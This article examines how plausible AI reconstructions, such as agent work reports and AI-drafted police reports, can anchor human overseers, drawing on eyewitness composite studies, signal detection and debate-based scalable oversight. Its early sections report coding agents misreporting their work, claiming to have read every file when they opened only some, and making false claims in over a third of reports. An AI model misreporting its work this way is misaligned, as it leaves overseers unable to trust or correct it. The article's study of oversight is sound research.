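# How plausible AI reconstructions anchor and distort human overseers' judgments

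## Composites, anchoring and human oversight of AI

People often judge evidence through someone else's account of it. A detective works from a police sketch and a manager from a summary, which is increasingly written by an AI system. An AI reconstruction is an image, report, summary or explanation in which an AI system restates or fills in source material, including parts it could not know. Source material is the original event, recording, document or log of what an AI system did. Examples of reconstructions include a program's guess at the hidden half of a masked face and a coding assistant's message at the end of a job about what it did. Researchers in psychology and AI safety study how such accounts affect the people who read them. AI safety researchers are concerned with overseers, the people who must judge whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable.

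### An agent's report and a witness's composite

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the code of a payments service and asked them whether to release it. These agents are AI systems that open files and run commands by themselves. The researchers had planted four defects in the code's 221 files. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules, "not a sample", but the transcript contains text from only 175 of them. The agent found three of the defects. The fourth, a running account balance that ignores the direction of each entry, was in one of the 46 files it never opened.

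Suppose a release manager reads that report before looking at any code. It describes three real defects and gives an exact scope, so she will probably spend her time on those three and not check the statement code. Smyth and colleagues did not test this, because they measured what agents report and had no human readers. Their run shows that a report can be wrong on an important point, but not whether a person would believe it. They also made their tasks deliberately demanding, because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and that rate can't be assumed to hold in everyday work.

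Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from everyday coding sessions against the records of the work that preceded them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In one session, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command it should have run.

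Even a report with no false claims omits most of the work, partly because summaries are meant to be selective. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 sessions from the same collection and found that a report mentioned about one in eleven actions. They also compared each report with the agent's earlier stated plan. The more the work had departed from the plan, the more the report leaned towards the plan, although reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. This is roughly what one would expect if agents fill gaps with what ought to have happened, but the study measured resemblance and cannot establish the cause.

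Sporer, Tredoux and colleagues (2020), in *Does exposure to facial composites damage eyewitness memory?*, describe a hypothetical robbery with two witnesses. Witness A works with a police artist or a computer program to build a facial composite, a likeness of the robber's face based on A's memory, and the police publish it. Witness B sees the composite in the news and later has to say whether the police have the right man. Like the release manager, B has taken in someone else's detailed account before giving a judgment that was supposed to be B's own.

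Researchers distinguish the effect of building a composite on the witness who builds it (the construction effect) from the effect of seeing it on a witness who did not help build it (the exposure effect). The exposure effect is the closer comparison for an overseer, who reads an agent's report but did not write it.

Police often use facial composites. Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues (2021), in *Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?*, cite one police service, in a city of 3.5 million people, that produced more than 500 of them. Laboratory studies have often found the likeness poor, although newer systems may do better. A poor likeness can lead police to the wrong person even if it doesn't affect anyone's memory. Police in the United States arrested Kirk Bloodsworth largely because he resembled a composite of a suspected child murderer, and he spent nine years in prison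 before his exoneration. Experiments on witnesses test whether the composite also changes what a witness can recognise afterwards.

### How a lineup tests a memory

In a lineup, a witness looks at a suspect among several fillers, people the police know to be innocent, and either picks someone or rejects the whole lineup. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, explain that fillers help protect an innocent suspect from a witness's mistake. Picking a filler is a fairly harmless error because nobody will arrest the filler, while picking an innocent suspect strengthens the case against someone the police already distrust. Fillers provide this protection only if they fit the witness's description about as well as the suspect does.

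A target-present lineup contains the culprit, while a target-absent lineup has an innocent suspect in the culprit's place. Unlike police, experimenters can know which kind they have assembled. *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection* uses two films of staged crimes with different culprits. Each lineup has one suspect and five fillers. In target-absent lineups, the innocent suspect is a culprit from the film the participant did not see, so culprits and innocent suspects do not differ systematically.

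Experiments need both target-present and target-absent lineups because a witness can fail to pick the culprit either because the memory has got worse or because the witness has become more careful about picking anyone. In a 2005 experiment by Wells and colleagues, half of the people who had seen a composite picked nobody from a target-present lineup, compared with a tenth of the control group. Sporer and colleagues point out that without a target-absent lineup, nobody can tell whether the same caution would have protected an innocent suspect. Only three of the ten exposure experiments they located used target-absent lineups. This gap matters most for what they call a mix-up, in which the witness picks an innocent person because that person resembles a misleading composite.

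There is also some evidence that noticing a culprit and noticing a culprit's absence are separate abilities. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* uses published data to estimate each ability separately. In most of the data sets, witnesses detected the culprit's presence quite often but the culprit's absence considerably less often.

Signal detection theory supplies the standard way to pull memory and caution apart. It starts from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of target-present lineups in which witnesses pick the culprit. The false-alarm rate is the share of target-absent lineups in which they pick an innocent person. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

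d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The first quantity, sensitivity, measures how well a judge tells true cases from false ones, and zero means no better than chance. The second, the criterion, measures how much evidence the judge demands before saying yes. A positive c belongs to a cautious judge and a negative c to a willing one. Some made-up figures show why hits alone settle nothing:

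| Invented group | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw no composite | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| Saw a composite, memory worse | 50% | 31% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Saw a composite, only more cautious | 50% | 7% | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The two composite groups have the same hit rate, but one has lost most of its ability to tell the guilty from the innocent, while the other has lost none.

The formulas fit best when a witness sees one person and answers yes or no, a procedure that *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* calls a showup. With a lineup of six faces, researchers have to decide what counts as a false alarm. Tredoux and colleagues counted any pick from a target-absent lineup, because most of the studies they gathered had not separated innocent suspects from fillers. Their false alarms therefore include both dangerous picks of innocent suspects and harmless picks of fillers.

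### Ways an account can mislead

Contamination is a loss of accuracy or independence in a person's judgment caused by seeing someone else's account of the evidence. A judgment can lose its independence even if it remains accurate. For example, if witness B agrees with witness A only because B studied A's composite, the police will think they have two independent witnesses when they have only one.

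Two of the narrower terms concern memory. The misinformation effect occurs when misleading information encountered after an event distorts a person's memory of it. In experiments that Sporer and colleagues review, people who saw a composite with an added moustache later reported a moustache that the culprit never had. Source monitoring means keeping track of where a memory came from. It fails when a witness finds a face in the lineup familiar and cannot tell that the familiarity comes from the composite on the evening news. This error is more likely because the witness saw the composite more recently than the culprit, and perhaps several times.

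Other terms concern judgment and apply even when nobody has to remember anything. Anchoring occurs when the first account or number a person sees influences their later judgment. For example, a reviewer who would otherwise have rated a risk 6 out of 10 rates it 3 after reading a score of 2. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) define two more terms in *Confirmation bias*. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it, as when an engineer approves a change because the agent reported success, even though the same screen shows a failed test. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, whatever its source. A reviewer convinced that a program is sound will tend to assume that an odd line in it is deliberate.

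These overlap, and a single bad approval could involve all of them. An overseer's employer usually cares about the result, overreliance, which means following an AI system when it is wrong.

These biases matter most for AI safety in scalable oversight, the study of methods meant to let people judge AI systems whose work they could not fully check unaided. In debate, for example, two copies of a powerful model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Ideally, that person has no prior opinion and does not know which answer the model would give. Recchia and colleagues doubt that these conditions will often hold in practice. Judges may see the model's output before or during the evaluation, or guess what it will be, and they may presume the model is competent simply because somebody is paying them to evaluate it.

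### How far advice moves a judgment

Sensitivity and criterion need yes-or-no answers. For numerical judgments researchers use the weight of advice, which *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* calculates as:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose an overseer puts the chance of a serious defect at 20%. She then reads the AI's report, which puts it at 4%, and revises her estimate to 12%. Her weight of advice is (12 − 20) / (4 − 20), or 0.5, so she has moved halfway to the AI's figure. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the report and 1 if she had adopted its figure. People occasionally overshoot the advice, which gives a weight above 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows the common practice of resetting such weights to 1.

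Studies of advice typically report an average weight of about 0.3, which suggests that people favour their own first opinion. But the same average can describe groups that are very different to an overseer's employer. A group scores 0.3 if everyone moves three tenths of the way towards the advice, or if three people in ten adopt it outright and the other seven ignore it. The measure also requires a judge-first procedure, in which people record their own view before they see the AI's. It therefore cannot describe the release manager, who read the report before forming an independent opinion. It also doesn't show whether moving was wise, since even a weight of 1 is ideal when the advice is right.

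### What the judge can still check

How much an account can distort a judgment, and by what route, depends on whether the judge can get back to the source material.

In a memory-only situation, the source material is gone. Witness B cannot see the robbery again, so B's only record is memory, which the composite may compete with or alter.

In an easy-check situation, the source material is at hand and checking takes little effort. The developer with the missing tables, for example, found the answer by restarting the server. A report can still mislead someone in this situation, even though it leaves the evidence unchanged. A confident account may make checking seem unnecessary, or it may influence how the person interprets the evidence.

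In a hard-check situation, the judge has the source material but lacks the skill or time to check it. Recchia and colleagues tested this by asking people without specialist knowledge to answer difficult questions while conversing with an older GPT-4 model, whose direct answers were right 75% of the time. Participants who simply copied those answers would quite possibly have scored higher than they would have alone. Some reliance on the model is therefore sensible, but it becomes a problem on the questions the model gets wrong.

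One report can fall into more than one of these situations. Smyth and colleagues also asked agents to check 240 files of mathematical proofs, and one agent opened a single file but claimed to have read them all in full. Anyone with the transcript could disprove that claim in a minute, but finding the faulty steps in three of the proofs requires a mathematician and much more time.

The comparison between faces and AI oversight therefore has to be tested, and there are reasons to expect it to fail in some respects. Confusion about the source of a memory may explain why B picks the wrong man, but it cannot explain why a reviewer with the log open approves bad work. A composite also comes from one person's fading memory of a face, whereas an agent writes its report with much of the record still available. So the report could be far more accurate than any composite, although the false claims that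 Yang and colleagues found show that it often is not.

As in lineup research, an experiment on overseers needs sound AI work as well as faulty work. If the AI's answer is wrong in every trial, a person who rejects everything looks like a perfect overseer, just as a witness who never picks anyone looks perfect on lineups that don't include the culprit. The experiment also needs some participants who judge the evidence without seeing the AI's account.

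## The view that a plausible reconstruction contaminates judgment

On this view, a convincing account can do harm even when its reader is careful and honest, because the reader no longer has a separate opinion to compare it with. The idea comes mostly from research on witnesses, and most reviews of composite viewing focus on a single paper. In *Building face composites can harm lineup identification performance*, Wells, Charman and Olson (2005) tested whether building a composite harms the builder's memory of a face.

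### Two experiments on composites

In the first experiment, 150 people each studied a photograph of a face for three minutes while rating the person on ten traits such as attractiveness and intelligence. They then described the face in words. After that the control group went home, a second group built composites on a computer, and each member of a third group looked at a composite that one of the builders had made. The researchers used 50 different faces, so the result does not depend on one odd-looking target. Two days later everyone saw six photographs, always including the target, and could pick one or reject them all.

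| Group | Picked the target | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 84% | 6% | 10% |
| Viewed someone else's composite | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| Built a composite | 10% | 30% | about 60% |

Viewers' rate of correct picks was 40 points lower than controls', but they picked fillers no more often. Builders did much worse and picked fillers five times as often as controls.

Viewing a composite also seemed to make confidence less informative. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was .59 among controls, which is high for this kind of research, but .12 among viewers. This matters because police and juries often have little except a witness's confidence to go on. Part of the drop may have another explanation. Sporer and colleagues note that these figures combine people who picked someone with people who picked nobody, and that confidence is generally a poor guide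 to accuracy among those who picked nobody, a group that included far more of the viewers than of the controls. Two 1994 studies by Franzen and Sporer reported the groups separately, but their results for people who picked someone disagree. Without a composite, confidence tracked accuracy fairly well in one study (.42) and not at all in the other (.00).

The viewers are the closest match to an overseer reading an AI's report, but Wells and colleagues included them mainly as a comparison for the builders. The second experiment had no viewers. 200 people watched a film of a simulated crime, and some of them then built a composite. Two days later they saw a lineup either with or without the culprit. Using both kinds of lineup makes it possible to calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion. Controls had a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, so their d′ was 0.253 − (−0.842), or about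 1.10. Builders had a hit rate of 18% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, so their d′ was −0.915 − (−0.643), or about −0.27.

| Group | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Builders | 18% | 26% | −0.27 | 0.78 |

The builders did not do worse than chance, even though their d′ is negative. A hit requires picking the one right face, while a pick of any face in a target-absent lineup counts here as a false alarm. If the lineups had six photographs, as in the first experiment, someone who picked a face at random 26% of the time would pick the culprit only about 4% of the time, and builders did so 18% of the time. Dividing the false alarms evenly among six faces gives a d′ of roughly 2.1 for controls and 0.8 for builders. The exact values therefore mean little, but the gap between the groups is large with either way of counting false alarms, and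 greater caution alone can't explain it.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence that building a composite leads to false accusations. Wells and colleagues concluded that building one did not increase mistaken picks from lineups without the target. The rates of mistaken picks were 26% and 20%, a difference of about three people with about 50 in each group.

Later evidence does not support the result for builders. Tredoux and colleagues pooled 23 studies and found that building a composite had no significant effect on later identification, and these two experiments were outliers. Their analysis did not cover viewers. By then the idea had spread into law. A 2009 draft policy from Wisconsin's attorney general warned that making a composite can damage a witness's ability to identify the culprit, and law journals and some courts now cite "contamination" as settled. The court in *State v.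 Henderson* (2011), however, declined to make any finding without more research.

### How an account could displace a memory

The usual explanation is a failure of source monitoring. A witness who saw a face only briefly has a patchy memory of it. A composite shows a definite nose and hairline where the memory has gaps, and the witness has usually seen it more recently than the face. The witness may then mistake recognition of the composite for a memory of the crime. Familiarity also makes people more confident, whatever its source, so a witness who recognises the composite can sound as sure as one who recognises the culprit.

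AI image generators could strengthen the effect by making the likeness more vivid. According to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025), police in Goodyear, Arizona, have made a basic sketch from a witness's account and then used ChatGPT to turn it into a lifelike image. The program has to add details that no witness described. Slashdot's *Developers Created AI To Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified* quotes Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, on an earlier program that generated suspects' faces from lists of features. Lynch warned that a composite may replace a witness's hazy memory of the suspect and that a more realistic image makes this worse. The prediction is reasonable, but Lynch did not cite a comparison of realistic composites with crude ones.

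The viewers in the first experiment fit this explanation only in part. They saw the composite soon after the face and two days before the lineup, so by then neither image was much more recent than the other. They also did not pick the wrong person more often, but the researchers had not put anyone in the lineup to resemble the composite, so a mix-up had little chance to occur. The composites were also poor. In a pilot study, people matched them to the right face only about 25% of the time. A viewer whose memory had shifted towards such a composite would pick nobody, because nobody in the lineup would look right. A viewer whose memory was intact but who had stopped trusting it would also pick nobody, so the experiment cannot separate these two possibilities.

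### Police reports drafted by AI

Civil-liberties and legal critics of AI-drafted police reports now press this argument hardest. Their main target is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells body cameras and Tasers. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person narrative. The officer fills in some blanks, edits the text and swears that it is true.

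In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2024) treats a recording and an officer's memory as two separate pieces of evidence. Each includes things the other misses. For example, the officer may have noticed that somebody seemed frightened when the camera didn't capture it. If the report merely rewrites the recording, only one piece of evidence is left, along with a summary that can "contaminate the officer's memory". Stanley therefore wants officers to give their own statement before they see any video or other evidence.

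One of Stanley's examples does not depend on memory. An officer searches someone without legal grounds. The microphone picks up a background remark that would have justified the search, but the officer doesn't hear it. The AI includes the remark in the draft report, and the officer signs it. Every sentence in the report may be accurate, but it will mislead a judge about what the officer knew at the time.

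Green (2025), in *AI-Generated Police Reports*, a brief for a network of elected prosecutors, is more concerned that officers no longer write the reports themselves. Writing a report makes an officer retrace the incident step by step, while approving a draft is more passive and probably leaves a weaker memory. Cases can take months or years to reach trial, and officers often refresh their memories from their reports before testifying. An officer who overlooks a false detail in the draft may therefore reread it before trial in what appears to be his or her own account. The first-person wording could make it even harder for the officer to remember where the detail came from.

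At least one such error has come to light. In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, announced that it would not accept AI-drafted narratives. It had seen an "otherwise excellent" report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. The prosecutors thought a reviewing officer with a pile of reports and a deadline could easily miss this error, and would then have no way to show in court that it was an oversight and not a lie.

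It is hard to find out how often this happens. An Axon executive told prosecutors that the company deliberately does not store the original draft, so nobody can later compare it with what the officer signed. Axon also offers a setting that inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers are reading, but its chief executive conceded that most agencies did not want it. The stakes in minor cases are higher than they may look because the police report is often the only official record of what happened (Ferguson, 2025, *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*).

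These critics relied on general research about memory and about what people retain when a machine does part of their thinking. Experiments on how AI-written police reports affect memory came later, including one with 432 participants in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026). In a more recent post, the ACLU goes further than the white paper and calls the contamination problem "not even theoretically solvable". That seems too strong, given that Stanley's own paper proposes a partial solution. Officers could dictate what they remember, and a computer could transcribe and tidy it while the department keeps the audio. This is close to a judge-first procedure, and it suggests that the real objection is to officers reading the machine's version before giving their own.

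### The value of an independent checker

Stanley's point about separate pieces of evidence also applies to the oversight of AI. Unlike an officer, an overseer usually was not at the scene and so has no memory of the event to protect. The overseer's independent contribution is their own reading of the source material.

That contribution is valuable because a checker who works separately will often catch what the system got wrong. The number of bad cases that get through is:

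errors let through = the AI's errors × the share of those errors that the checker misses

Suppose an AI system gets 10 in every 100 cases wrong, and a checker who hasn't seen the AI's account misses 30% of those errors, so 3 get through. Suppose also that the account reads as smoothly for wrong answers as for right ones, and that reading it first raises the checker's miss rate to 80%, so 8 get through. These figures are invented, but they show how an organisation could misjudge its own safety. If it measured the checker's skill on cases without an AI account, it would expect 3 missed errors in every 100 cases and get 8.

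Adding a second checker may not help much if both checkers have read the same persuasive account. Two people who each miss 30% of errors independently would together let through about 1 of the 10 errors (10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9). A pair who had both read the account could let through 6 to 8, depending on how far it misleads them about the same cases.

The problem would be worse if the account had a consistent slant. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) notes that the companies whose software drafts these reports also sell products that appear in them, including licence-plate readers and Tasers. They could train the software to leave those products out or describe them favourably. Stanley doubts that any company does this yet. If one did, every officer using the software would get reports with the same slant, and comparing the reports would not expose it.

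This argument would hold even if the composite experiments were wrong and reading an account never altered memory, as long as the account made people less likely to notice the AI's errors.

### What the argument has to assume

Both the memory argument and the independence argument depend on the account being wrong about something important. In the studies that Sporer and colleagues reviewed, people who saw an accurate composite generally did no worse than people who saw none. The assumption is easy to accept for AI reports, since Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in more than a third of the coding reports they checked. An AI would have to be very reliable before its remaining errors stopped mattering, especially if people checked it less carefully as it improved.

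The critics' argument also requires that readers fail to notice the errors. The ACLU's own post describes a study that offers some evidence against this. In it, 92 senior police officers, who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports, read 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. They could not tell which were which, yet they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. So fluent writing did not win these readers over. But they had not been at the incidents and could judge only how accurate a report seemed. It is also much easier to sense that a report is a bit weak than to notice that it includes an officer who was never there.

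This view also depends on the assumption that the checker would have done better alone. That is plausible for an officer who has just come from the scene, but less obvious for a release manager with hundreds of files of unfamiliar code, who might miss 80% of the defects with or without the AI's report. In that case the report does not make her review worse, and it may point her to some defects she would otherwise have missed.

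Finally, the illustration counts only the errors that get through and ignores the 90 sound cases. Suppose the checker who worked alone also rejected 18 of those by mistake, while the checker who had read the account rejected only 1. Then d′ is about 1.4 for both, so the second checker can tell good work from bad as well as the first but demands more evidence before rejecting anything. The second checker also makes fewer mistakes overall, 9 compared with 21. Reading the account did harm overall only if the 5 extra bad approvals do more damage than the 17 needless rejections it prevented. That may well be true for a payments system or a criminal charge, but it often won't be for routine work.

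## The view that relying on an AI's account is reasonable and often necessary

A person who changes their mind after reading an AI's answer may be reasoning well. If the AI is usually right and the person often isn't, moving towards the AI's answer will correct more mistakes than it causes. And when the work is long or specialised, a person who refuses the AI's help will often check it poorly or not at all.

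### When following the AI is the better bet

Take a reviewer who answers two-option questions, such as whether a piece of code is safe to release, and who is right 55% of the time on her own. An AI is right 75% of the time, as the GPT-4 model in Recchia and colleagues' experiment was. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the reviewer is no more likely to slip on the questions the AI gets wrong than on any others. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of questions of each kind:

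| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41.25% | 33.75% |
| AI wrong | 13.75% | 11.25% |

The reviewer and the AI disagree on 47.5% of questions, and in those cases the AI is right about 71% of the time (.3375/(.3375 + .1375)). If the reviewer knows nothing else and wants to be right as often as possible, she should adopt the AI's answer whenever they disagree. A researcher watching her would see her agree with the AI on every question, including the ones it got wrong, and might call that bias, even though it is the best policy open to her.

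Constant deference raises her score from 55% to 75%, but it would also make her useless as a check, because she would catch none of the AI's errors. If she had kept to her own answers, she would have caught 55% of those errors, but she would also have wrongly overruled the AI on 33.75% of all questions. Her average accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well she detects errors, which is what an employer who hired her to find the AI's mistakes would need to know.

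She can do better if she knows when to trust herself. Suppose her 55% comes from being certain, and correct, on one question in ten and guessing on the rest. If the AI is equally good on both kinds of question, she should overrule it only when she is certain. Her accuracy is then 77.5%, better than the AI's, and she catches a tenth of its errors. There is similar evidence from face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) describes earlier studies in which combining people's similarity ratings with an algorithm's gave better accuracy than either alone. Unlike a yes or no answer, a rating shows how sure someone is. But the researchers combined the ratings themselves, so nobody had to decide how far to trust the algorithm.

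A reviewer can also be justified in overruling an AI that is probably right if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose half of all releases are safe, the reviewer and the AI each err equally often in both directions, and approving an unsafe release does three times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The reviewer should then approve a release only if it is more than 75% likely to be safe. When the AI judges a release safe, that likelihood is about 79% if she agrees and 71% if she disagrees. She should therefore block the release if she disagrees, even though she knows she is more likely to be wrong than the AI is.

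### Does agreement with an AI show anchoring?

Psychologists often demonstrate anchoring with a number that carries no information, so any influence it has is plainly a mistake. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman showed people a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked them to estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

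An AI's answer usually carries information, yet some researchers describe its influence as anchoring. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), for example, calls AI recommendations "a form of anchoring". In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), Collins argues that this label is usually wrong. His main example is a pair of experiments that Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues report in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020).

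Rastogi and colleagues define the bias precisely. For a question with two options, they model a person's final odds in favour of one option as:

final odds = (evidence)^α × (AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each of the first two terms is a ratio that measures how strongly that item favours one option over the other. If all three exponents are 1, this is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs. Anchoring bias means that β is above 1, so the AI's answer counts for more than it should. The researchers measured how often people agreed with the AI instead of measuring β, because agreement rises with β. But agreement also rises when people believe the AI is more accurate, and the experiments misled people about its accuracy.

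In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from facts such as their absences and past failures. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice questions on which it was. In the 36 test questions that followed, the AI's answers were right only 58.3% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct ones. Workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each question. On the reversed questions, they disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other questions they disagreed only about 10% of the time, however long they had. (Collins finds that last figure so low that he suspects an error in the chart.)

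Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time helps people adjust away from the anchor. Collins objects that they could observe only how often people disagreed with the AI, which looks the same whether people adjust too little or simply defer. One worker might start from the AI's "pass", move towards "fail" as she reads about the student's absences, and run out of time. Another might plan to accept the AI's answer unless he spots a clear reason not to, and he is more likely to spot one in 25 seconds than in 10. Both will disagree with the AI more often when they have longer. The second worker's rule is sensible if the AI really is 85% accurate.

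Another problem is that everyone in this experiment saw the AI's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from people simply doing the task better with more time. The effect was also barely distinguishable from zero.

The false accuracy figure could have produced much of the agreement by itself. An answer from a source that is right 85% of the time should multiply the odds by .85/.15, or about 5.7, while an answer from a source that is right 58.3% of the time should multiply them by only 1.4. A worker who believed the researchers and applied Bayes' theorem without bias would therefore give the AI's answer as much weight, and agree with it as often, as a severely biased worker who knew the true figure and had a β of about 5.

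For the second experiment, the researchers built a weaker AI by withholding from it three facts that the workers could see, such as weekly study hours. They again told workers that it was 85% accurate, though it was right about 60% of the time. Workers without AI help did better than the others on questions the AI got wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence of harm from anchoring. Collins replies that people could have avoided that loss only by ignoring the AI. On questions the AI got right, the workers with AI help did much better, and overall accuracy was roughly the same in every group. Arrangements that led people to reject more of the AI's wrong answers also led them to reject more of its right ones, which looks more like a greater willingness to reject answers than a better ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

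Collins thinks people rely on good models too little more often than too much. In a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues that he reanalysed, people who chose to use a statistical model and could change ten of its forecasts were less accurate than the model alone. He also cites Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone, except on creative tasks. This supports Collins's view in cases where the AI was the better of the two.

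His criticism of the label seems right, but the errors can still do harm. If a vendor tells a release manager that its agent's reports are 85% accurate when they are 60% accurate, she will approve bad work however well she reasons. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy, because a manager who is deferring sensibly to a false figure needs the true one rather than a warning about cognitive bias.

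### Work that people cannot judge unaided

So far the reviewer has had at least a weak opinion of her own, but on some tasks she may have no useful opinion at all. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe tasks of increasing difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot, but can recognise success when they see it. On harder tasks still, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice unless something points it out. An overseer who avoids AI accounts on such tasks stays independent but has no way to assess the answer reliably.

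The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a model lists the faults in an answer and a person decides which are real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tested this early on with professional raters. When they had a model's critiques, the raters reported more faults, including more serious ones, in about the same time, and gave the answers lower ratings. But some of the faults they reported may not have been real, and the lower ratings could partly reflect a stricter criterion. Most of the faults they reported with this help drew on the model's critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. So an overseer who uses critiques to avoid deferring to one AI account may end up deferring to another.

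A critique can have flaws too, and so can a critique of the critique. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to follow this chain to its end. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and training rewards each of them only for convincing the human judge. In their example, the agents debate where to go on holiday, with one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, but the first agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The dispute has now narrowed to one point that the judge can check, so she doesn't have to compare everything about the two destinations.

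Suppose, for example, that an agent states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge can't count them. The agent must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The agent then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

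Irving and colleagues make the general point using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A judge who can do only quick calculations can check a single agent's answers to a class of problems called NP. If two perfect players debate in front of her, she can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

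This argument depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the winning strategy, and agents that learn to win will learn to be honest. The researchers tested the claim in a small game with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits by revealing pixels in turn to a third program, the judge. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, but when an honest program and a lying one chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

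The honest player's advantage was much smaller, at 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, when the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit at the start. The rules also let players choose misleading pixels but not invent them. An AI agent reporting on its own work can invent evidence, so a human judge would need some way to look at the disputed file or log.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that human judges might fail. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so an honest agent may be unable to persuade a judge to give up a false claim she likes. In a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, the last disputed step may involve concepts she has never encountered. The original theory also allowed the honest agent an unrealistic amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras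 (2023) designed debates that an honest agent can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest agent that uses vastly more. This solves the mathematical problem, but experiments are needed to show whether people can judge such debates well.

### AI advice about eyewitnesses

Research on eyewitnesses provides some evidence that AI advice can help people tell true cases from false ones. After a witness picks someone from a lineup, police and jurors are not good at deciding whether to believe the witness. *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them*, a doctoral thesis, found that people who watched videos of real identifications could not tell correct ones from incorrect ones. They took account of how confident and how quick the witness seemed, but misjudged how much effort the witness needed to remember.

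A witness's choice of words is another clue to accuracy. Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022) found in *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses* that verbal statements of confidence help predict accuracy even when the witness has also given a numerical confidence rating. An AI trained on such statements may therefore detect cues that a juror would miss.

Kelso and colleagues first tested whether such an AI could correct a particular bias. People trust a confident witness who mentions a feature ("I remember his eyes") less than one who simply claims recognition ("I remember him"). In an experiment with 1,010 participants, which Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony* summarises, some participants saw an AI's estimate of how likely the identification was to be correct. The bias disappeared among those who rated the AI as very useful and persisted among those who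 distrusted it. But participants weren't assigned to find the AI useful, so those who did may have included many who were inclined to agree with it anyway. According to the same summary, all the identifications were correct, so the experiment could show that people became more trusting of some witnesses, but not that they became better at spotting mistaken ones.

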